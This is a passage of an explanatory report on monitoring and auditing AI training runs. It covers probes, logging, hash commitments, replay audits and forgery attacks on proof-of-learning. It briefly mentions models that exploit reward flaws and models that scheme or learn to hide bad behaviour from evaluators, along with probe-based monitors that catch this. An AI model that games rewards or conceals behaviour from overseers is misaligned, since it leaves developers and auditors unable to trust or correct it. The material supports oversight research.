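No single check is enough. For example, a damaged copy of a checkpoint would produce the same low score twice, but its loss wouldn't match the training log. Normal scores at the neighbouring checkpoints don't rule out a real change in the model, because the change could have lasted fewer than 500 steps.

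A change in answer format or a fault in the evaluation is the more plausible explanation, but the published scores aren't enough to determine which it was. It seems unlikely that the model forgot a large part of its knowledge and relearned it before the next test.

Other jumps in the same report clearly come from the measurements. The team used different test procedures in pretraining and mid-training, and warns readers not to treat the jump between the two curves as progress. One of the tables also seems to contain a mistake. It lists the largest model's average on IFEval, a test of following instructions, as 85.2 after the first stage of mid-training, but the two scores behind this average are 85.2 and 89.6, whose mean is 87.4. The printed average makes the gain in the next stage look like 4.8 points, when it was actually about 2.6.

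### Following a property inside the model

Engineers can also look for changes in the activations, usually with a probe. A probe is a small classifier that uses the activations to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is in French or an answer is wrong. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector a by a fixed set of weights w and compares the result with a threshold. Engineers need correctly labeled examples to fit the weights.

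One way to follow a property through training is to fit a new probe at every checkpoint, which shows when the activations first contain the information. The other is to use the same probe throughout, which takes less work, but the probe may stop working because the model has changed.

The first is that the representation can move. If the output of one layer rotates and the weights of the next layer rotate with it, the model behaves exactly as before, but a probe that still uses the old direction may fail.

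The threshold can also become wrong. If all scores rise by the same amount, the probe still ranks the examples correctly but flags too many of them.

Finally, the probe may have learned a property that merely correlated with the intended one in its training examples. If all the wrong answers in those examples were long, the probe may respond to length. It will then fail once the model starts writing short wrong answers, even if the representation hasn't changed.

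These failures look different. Suppose scores average 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative examples, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. The threshold is 0.5.

| Change after fitting the probe | Positives missed | False alarms | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.6% | None needed |
| The direction rotates by 60° | 50% | 0.6% | Fit a new probe |
| All scores rise by 0.3 | Almost none | 16% | Raise the threshold to 0.8 |
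| The probe responds to length, and length no longer depends on correctness | About 50% | About 50% | Collect new examples with varied lengths |

After the rotation, moving the threshold to 0.25 would also help, but error rates would still be about 11%. A new probe would bring them back to 0.6%.

To measure how quickly a probe decays, an engineer can fit one at each of several checkpoints and test every probe at all the others. The engineer should do this once on fixed text and once on new text from the current model. On fixed text, the examples and labels stay the same, so any decline comes from changes in the activations. On new text, changes in what the model writes can also cause a decline, which matters most in reinforcement learning.

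An angle between an old probe and a new one does not necessarily mean that the representation has moved, because many different directions can separate the same two groups. Even two probes from the same checkpoint may point in different directions if they use different examples. The angle between the old and new probes suggests that the representation has moved only if it is clearly larger than the angle between two such probes. The attention measurement in BERT avoids this problem because it uses the links between words rather than a fixed direction in the activations.

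Probes can find only properties that somebody has thought to label, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. If engineers train a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, they have to match the features afterwards, for example by checking which ones are active on the same words. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints. For a given word, a feature has the same strength at every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own vector for the feature's direction. If that vector's length is near zero at early checkpoints and grows later, the model probably developed the feature in between. A crosscoder can make two different features look like one, so engineers still need to read examples from each checkpoint.

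This analysis requires activations for the same text at every checkpoint. For the 3.7-billion-parameter K2 model, whose activation vectors have 2,560 entries, the activations for 10 million tokens take up about 51 gigabytes per layer at two bytes per number. Twenty checkpoints would take up about one terabyte per layer.

AI companies are also interested in using probes to monitor models. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models exploit flaws in their rewards, and describes probes that detect it in real time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described activation classifiers that run on every sampled token when its more capable models train with tools, and estimated that monitoring as a whole adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How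 It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that by late October, frontier reinforcement learning runs skipped the probe stage and went straight to review by another model.

### A procedure for finding hidden changes

The best first step is to record the loss on every token in a fixed set of held-out texts. For K2-Horizon's largest model, a forward pass over one million tokens takes about 1% as much arithmetic as a training step. Doing this at every 250-step checkpoint would add about 0.004% to the arithmetic of the run, and the losses would take up about 7 gigabytes in total. Engineers can then group the tokens by source, language or subject, and try new groupings after the run ends.

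The average loss over a small group of tokens is noisy, but measuring the same tokens at each checkpoint helps. If the change in a token's loss between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average change over 1,000 independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.016, so a fall of 0.05 would be clear. If engineers search for groups with unusual loss curves, they should describe each group by a rule, such as "digits that involve a carry", and test that rule on texts they didn't use in the search. Otherwise, they will find some groups that look interesting only by chance.

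Frequent small tests cover abilities that the loss doesn't measure well. With 200 fixed questions and a score of 80%, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so the test can detect a drop of 28 points but not one of 5. The log should include the score, the probability the model gives to the correct answer, the length of its answers, and the share of them that the scoring program couldn't read. A rise in unreadable answers would quickly show that the format had changed.

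The time between tests limits how precisely they can measure the length of a drop. If the 3.7-billion-parameter model was tested every 5,000 steps, its drop could have lasted anywhere from a single step to almost 10,000. Testing every 1,000 steps would narrow this to less than 2,000.

When a score drops, engineers should immediately stop deleting the checkpoints around it. A run that saves a checkpoint every 250 steps has 20 of them in 5,000 steps. If the score dropped once and stayed low until the failed test, engineers can find where the drop began in four or five tests by repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint of the remaining interval. This works only if the software keeps recent checkpoints until the test results are in. For the 3.7-billion-parameter model, the parameters alone take about 10 gigabytes per checkpoint, so keeping 40 checkpoints takes about 400 gigabytes. Replaying the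 training steps also requires the optimizer state, which brings each checkpoint to about 61 gigabytes.

For each example behind a score, engineers should also store the exact prompt, the model's full answer, the probabilities of its tokens, and the answer that the scoring program extracted. Each record should include the versions of the test software and settings, and a checksum of the parameters. At 1,000 tokens per answer and eight bytes per token, 200 answers take up less than 2 megabytes. For probes, keeping the labelled text is more useful than keeping the activations, because anyone with the checkpoint can recalculate the activations from the text, even for layers that nobody recorded.

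## What outsiders can see and how they can check it

Anyone who has a model's checkpoints can recalculate many quantities that nobody logged. Regulators, auditors and outside researchers often don't have the checkpoints, so their checks depend on what the developer gives them. A developer may grant some of the kinds of access below without the others, such as showing an auditor its logs but not its weights, or publishing weights without logs.

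| Access | What it allows | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Test scores, and the loss on chosen texts if the service returns token probabilities | Anything inside the network or about its training |
| Final weights | Activations, attention logits, weight norms, gradients and curvature at the end of training | How the model got there |
| Intermediate checkpoints | The same measurements at each saved step, and roughly when an ability appeared | Events between checkpoints |
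| Checkpoints with optimizer state, data order and training code | Replays of any stretch after a checkpoint, with extra measurements | Faults that don't recur in a replay |
| Exported logs | Spikes, restarts and trends at every logged step | Whether the values are true, and anything the developer left out |
| Live read access | Values as the run produces them, including those from branches that engineers later discard | Quantities the developer doesn't record |
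| The right to add instruments | Any quantity the run has time to compute | What happened before the auditor arrived |

### What is lost if nobody records it

An auditor can calculate sharpness or attention logits from a saved checkpoint years later. For the steps between checkpoints, someone has to replay the training, which may not reproduce the original run exactly.

Some records can't be recreated. A defective chip may not repeat its error, so the only evidence is what the run saved at the time, such as each rank's gradient norm. In reinforcement learning, the model samples text at random and may act on websites that later change. Its responses, the tool outputs, the sampling probabilities and the text each grader read are lost unless the software stored them. Engineers may delete the checkpoints and log entries of discarded branches, and the reason for a rollback survives only if somebody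 wrote it down.

### What the K2-Horizon release lets outsiders verify

*K2-Horizon* published 380 checkpoints of six models, the logs of 58 training runs, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories. Closed developers publish far less. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, found that OpenAI disclosed nothing about its five largest public datasets, so an outsider couldn't assemble even a typical batch of its training text.

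With the K2 release, an outsider can test the log against a checkpoint by loading the weights saved at some step, running the next batch through the model and comparing the loss with the logged value. The largest model's final weights take up 758 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter, and fit on one server with eight H200 chips. A forward pass over a full batch would take that server roughly eight minutes if the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. The 16-bit format shouldn't distort the loss much, because the original run also converted its weights to 16 bits for the forward pass.

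The test is much more sensitive with the exact batch. With other text from the same mix, the loss varies by about 0.012 between batches, so a logged value that is 0.01 too low would go unnoticed. Rebuilding the exact batch requires every dataset in its original order. The list of released datasets covers the team's web text and synthetic data, but the training mix also included public and multilingual datasets that an outsider may have to get elsewhere. For mid-training and post-training, the team published the pipelines that generated the data, but running them again may produce different text.

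Several other claims are easier to check. Outsiders can compute parameter norms from the weights alone and recount the loss spikes in the logs with the published formula. Mid-training of the 32-billion-parameter model started from the average of six checkpoints saved 5,000 steps apart. If the release includes all six, an outsider can average them and check whether the resulting model's loss matches the first loss in the mid-training log. If the checkpoints with sudden drops in some benchmark scores are available, rerunning the benchmarks on them might also explain the drops.

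Events between checkpoints are harder to verify. The release contains 68 checkpoints of the largest model, from all stages of training. Even if they all came from pretraining, they would be about 6,600 steps apart on average, and most of the loss spikes were far shorter.

The release lists eight logged runs for the largest model, but *K2-Horizon* describes at least 12 pieces of training: two pretraining phases, four mid-training stages, five reinforcement learning experts and a final round of fine-tuning. The team says it published logs for all stages, so some logs may cover several of them. An outsider would need to match each stage to a log to confirm that nothing is missing.

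### How a log can be selective or false

A log can mislead even if every number in it is correct. The developer may leave out failed runs, discarded branches or the one quantity that looked bad, or may export a smoothed curve. A log can also be false, with values that somebody edited or copied from a different run.

Simple inconsistencies can expose careless editing. Missing step numbers suggest deleted entries, and timestamps show whether the steps took a plausible amount of time. A careful forger would avoid these inconsistencies and report the correct loss and parameter norm at every checkpoint the auditor might receive, but could still falsify the values between those checkpoints.

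A developer can make a log much harder to edit unnoticed by publishing a cryptographic hash of it every hour during the run, with each hash also covering the previous one. A hash is usually 32 bytes long, however large the file, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. An auditor who later receives the log can recalculate the hashes and check whether anyone has changed, removed or inserted an entry. Hourly hashes for a four-month run take up less than 100 kilobytes and don't reveal the loss to competitors. If an entry contains only one number, the developer should add a random secret before hashing it, because a competitor could otherwise try every plausible loss until the hash matches.

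*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) applies this idea to the training data. The developer hashes every batch and arranges the hashes in a tree, where each higher entry is the hash of the two below it. The verifier later chooses which batches to inspect. For 450,000 batches the tree has 19 levels, so 19 hashes, or about 600 bytes, are enough to prove that a batch is in the tree without revealing any other batch.

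A commitment can't show that an entry was true when the developer wrote it. It also can't reveal a second run that the developer never logged.

### Replaying 250 steps

An auditor can check whether the entries were true by repeating part of the training. Suppose a developer claims that a run like the largest K2 run went from its checkpoint at step 100,000 to its checkpoint at step 100,250 by training on certain batches. The auditor loads the first checkpoint with its optimizer state and trains on the same batches with the same code. They then compare the loss at every step, and the weights at the end, with the developer's records.

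Repeating 250 of the run's 450,000 steps takes about 0.06% of its compute. At 40% of peak speed, that is roughly 800 GPU-hours, or 13 hours on 64 GPUs. The auditor also has to copy the starting checkpoint, which is about 4.6 terabytes.

With deterministic software and the same hardware setup, the weights should match bit for bit. Otherwise the auditor needs a tolerance, and replaying the segment twice is one way to set it. If the two replays end 0.1 apart and the weights moved by 5 over the segment, a tolerance of 0.3 allows for rounding differences but rejects a segment that ended at substantially different weights. A small deception could still pass, because replacing a few hundred of the segment's roughly one million sequences might move the weights by less than 0.3.

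Rounding also limits how far hashes can replace stored weights. Two sets of weights that differ in a single bit have unrelated hashes, so a developer who can't guarantee an exact match has to keep the weights for comparison.

The run has 1,800 segments of this length. To make forgery risky, the auditor should pick segments at random after the developer has committed to all the checkpoints. The number of replays needed depends on how many segments are false.

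| False segments out of 1,800 | Replays for a 95% chance of including a false one | Share of the run's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 29 | 1.6% |
| 18 | 275 | 15% |
| 1 | 1,710 | 95% |

Replays are therefore good at catching widespread falsification but would often miss a single altered stretch. They also require the developer to store many checkpoints. Storing all 1,800 checkpoints would take about 8,300 terabytes, 20 times as much as the K2 team kept. Saving a checkpoint every 5,000 steps makes storage manageable, but replaying one segment then takes 1.1% of the run's compute.

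An outsider who has only the public K2 weights can do a weaker version of this check. The final weights include neither Adam's running averages nor the more precise master copy, and the intermediate checkpoints may lack them too. The averages are easy to approximate because, with the K2 settings, old gradients soon have little effect on them. After 100 steps with β₂ = 0.95, older gradients make up only 0.6% of the second moment. The outsider can rebuild the averages by holding the weights fixed and calculating gradients on the 100 batches before the checkpoint, then replay 250 steps, for a total of 350 steps, or 0.08% of the run. Without a second checkpoint 250 steps later, they can compare only the loss curve and other logged values. A replay from the start of the second pretraining phase doesn't need this reconstruction, because the team discarded the optimizer state there.

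### Proof of learning and the attacks on it

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) turned replays into a formal procedure for proving who had trained a model. The trainer saves the settings, the order of the data and a series of checkpoints, which *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls a training transcript. A thief who copied only the final weights would not have the transcript. The method relies on the assumption that forging one takes at least as much compute as honest training.

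Later that year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed that forging a proof could take much less compute. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found that a verifier could block existing attacks by changing the check's settings, but it also presented new attacks that worked across different settings and took a fraction of the compute of earlier ones.

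A forger can exploit the tolerance. Suppose the random starting weights and the stolen final weights are 100 apart, and the verifier accepts any replay that ends within 0.01 of the claimed checkpoint. The forger places fake checkpoints 0.005 apart on a straight line between the two and claims a learning rate close to zero. Each replay barely moves the weights, so it ends about 0.005 from the next fake checkpoint and passes. The verifier can block this by requiring every segment to move the weights much farther than the tolerance, but that doesn't rule out cleverer forgeries.

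The 2022 paper concludes that nobody can build a provably robust check without a better theory of how training works. This is a strong reason not to treat a passed replay as proof, but replays can still make cheating harder. Many forgeries start from the final weights and work backwards. If the developer has to publish hashes of its checkpoints during training, a forger can't work backwards this way unless the real training finished before the first hash was published.

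An auditor also has to consider that a developer who really did train the model may lie about the data, which proof of learning wasn't designed to address. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose checks for this case. In one, the developer commits to a random seed before training. If the seed determines the starting weights and the data order, the developer can't choose a convenient version of either afterwards.

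Another check relies on a model's tendency to temporarily overfit recent training examples. Suppose a document's loss falls from 2.00 to 1.90 between two checkpoints, while the loss on similar documents not used in that stretch of training falls only to 1.99. The model probably trained on the first document between those checkpoints. Testing a full batch takes one forward pass at each checkpoint, about two-thirds of the compute of one training step. Choi and colleagues report that their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those known from research on proof of learning. The overfitting test covers only the examples an auditor thinks to try, so on its own it can't uncover a secret dataset.

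### Comparing the log with hardware records

Replaying a whole run would take as much compute as the original. An auditor can instead check whether the declared work accounts for the time the chips were in use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting and suggest combining it with replays of selected workloads.

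By the usual estimate, the K2 pretraining run needed 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of peak speed, this takes about 1.5 million GPU-hours and, at 700 watts per chip, about 1 gigawatt-hour of electricity. If a cluster's records showed 2 million GPU-hours, the developer would have to explain the extra 500,000. Discarded branches might account for some of them, but so would chips that ran at 30% instead of 40%. Hardware records can therefore reveal a large hidden run more easily than a small one.

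Power readings are even less specific and can't show which data the model trained on. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government trying to deceive inspectors could make it hard to classify a workload from its power use. They consider interviews and whistleblower programs likely to be effective. An employee may know about an unlogged run that no test of the log would reveal.

### What current rules and pledges provide

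The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, the code requires rigorous evaluations, methods that reduce the risk of a model hiding its abilities, and safety margins. CIO Dive reports that it also requires technical documentation that EU officials can review. The documentation listed in the AI Act includes the training method, the computing resources and the training time, but not step-by-step logs. The European Commission, unlike independent researchers, has the right to request more information, so officials might obtain logs in a particular case.

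California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to disclose how they manage risks, but it doesn't require them to let an outside auditor inspect their training logs. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that new laws increasingly base their reporting requirements on safety frameworks that the companies write themselves. Each company could therefore decide whether to promise access to its logs. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to keep supporting state legislation until Congress acts.

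The pledges of September 2026 could let outsiders see more. Anthropic promised to embed evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that this includes observing training. Taken literally, this covers live logs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House document later that month, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That pledge concerns safety practices in general and doesn't specifically promise access to training logs.

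On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its list of what they may receive, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The list doesn't mention loss curves or optimizer statistics, but some of the agreements cover other training records:

- METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can sample its checkpoints, the model's responses and records from the systems that monitor misbehavior.
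- Apollo Research will receive selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training.
- Goodfire will analyze the inside of models to help monitor and debug training runs, which comes closest to the right to add instruments. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training, so its work depends less on training logs.

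This is wider access than outside testers of GPT-5 had in 2025. Those testers received early checkpoints and the final candidate models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). But the blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the wider access still falls well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules.

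### Trade secrets, security and the auditors' replies

Developers worry that embedded evaluators could take confidential information to rivals. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the measures under discussion include having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. The concern is reasonable for training logs, because a detailed log can reveal the learning rate, the batch size and which changes worked, and a competitor could use these to run fewer experiments. Wider access to checkpoints also creates more opportunities to steal the weights.

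The same information can be essential for judging risk, and Reuters reports that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI offers a partial solution. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones.

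Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint won't be enough to assess scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. It wants third parties to also examine intermediate checkpoints, the model's responses during training, reward signals and the developer's reaction to warning signs. An auditor who has only the final weights can't tell whether training removed a bad behavior or taught the model to hide it.

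Money also affects independence. Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already have a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such commercial ties. Access can depend on whether employees feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed their account.

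In November, OpenAI disclosed a training measurement that labs usually keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports the loss of the company's pretrained models on a fixed set of held-out data, from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. He acknowledges that publishing these figures helps competitors but considers shared safety measures more urgent. He wants labs to agree on limits based partly on this loss.

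The disclosure is a summary of finished models, not a log of any run, and outsiders can't verify it without OpenAI's pretrained models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says the models were measured on a snapshot of company code. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored 0.819 with one of its own models on the same data. Another lab can therefore use the measure, but Microsoft's result doesn't confirm OpenAI's figures.

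Comparisons between labs also depend on how each model splits text into tokens. A loss of 0.8 per token with four bytes per token and a loss of 1.0 with five bytes per token both come to 0.2 per byte, so the two models predict the text equally well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

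Some methods could let auditors check a log without seeing it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that evaluators have secrets too, and explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to protect both sides. Scher and Thiergart discuss using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The developer could load a checkpoint, a batch and the log into it, and the auditor's program would recalculate the loss and release only whether it matched. The auditor would still need hashes published during training to know that the developer had loaded the original log, and Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.
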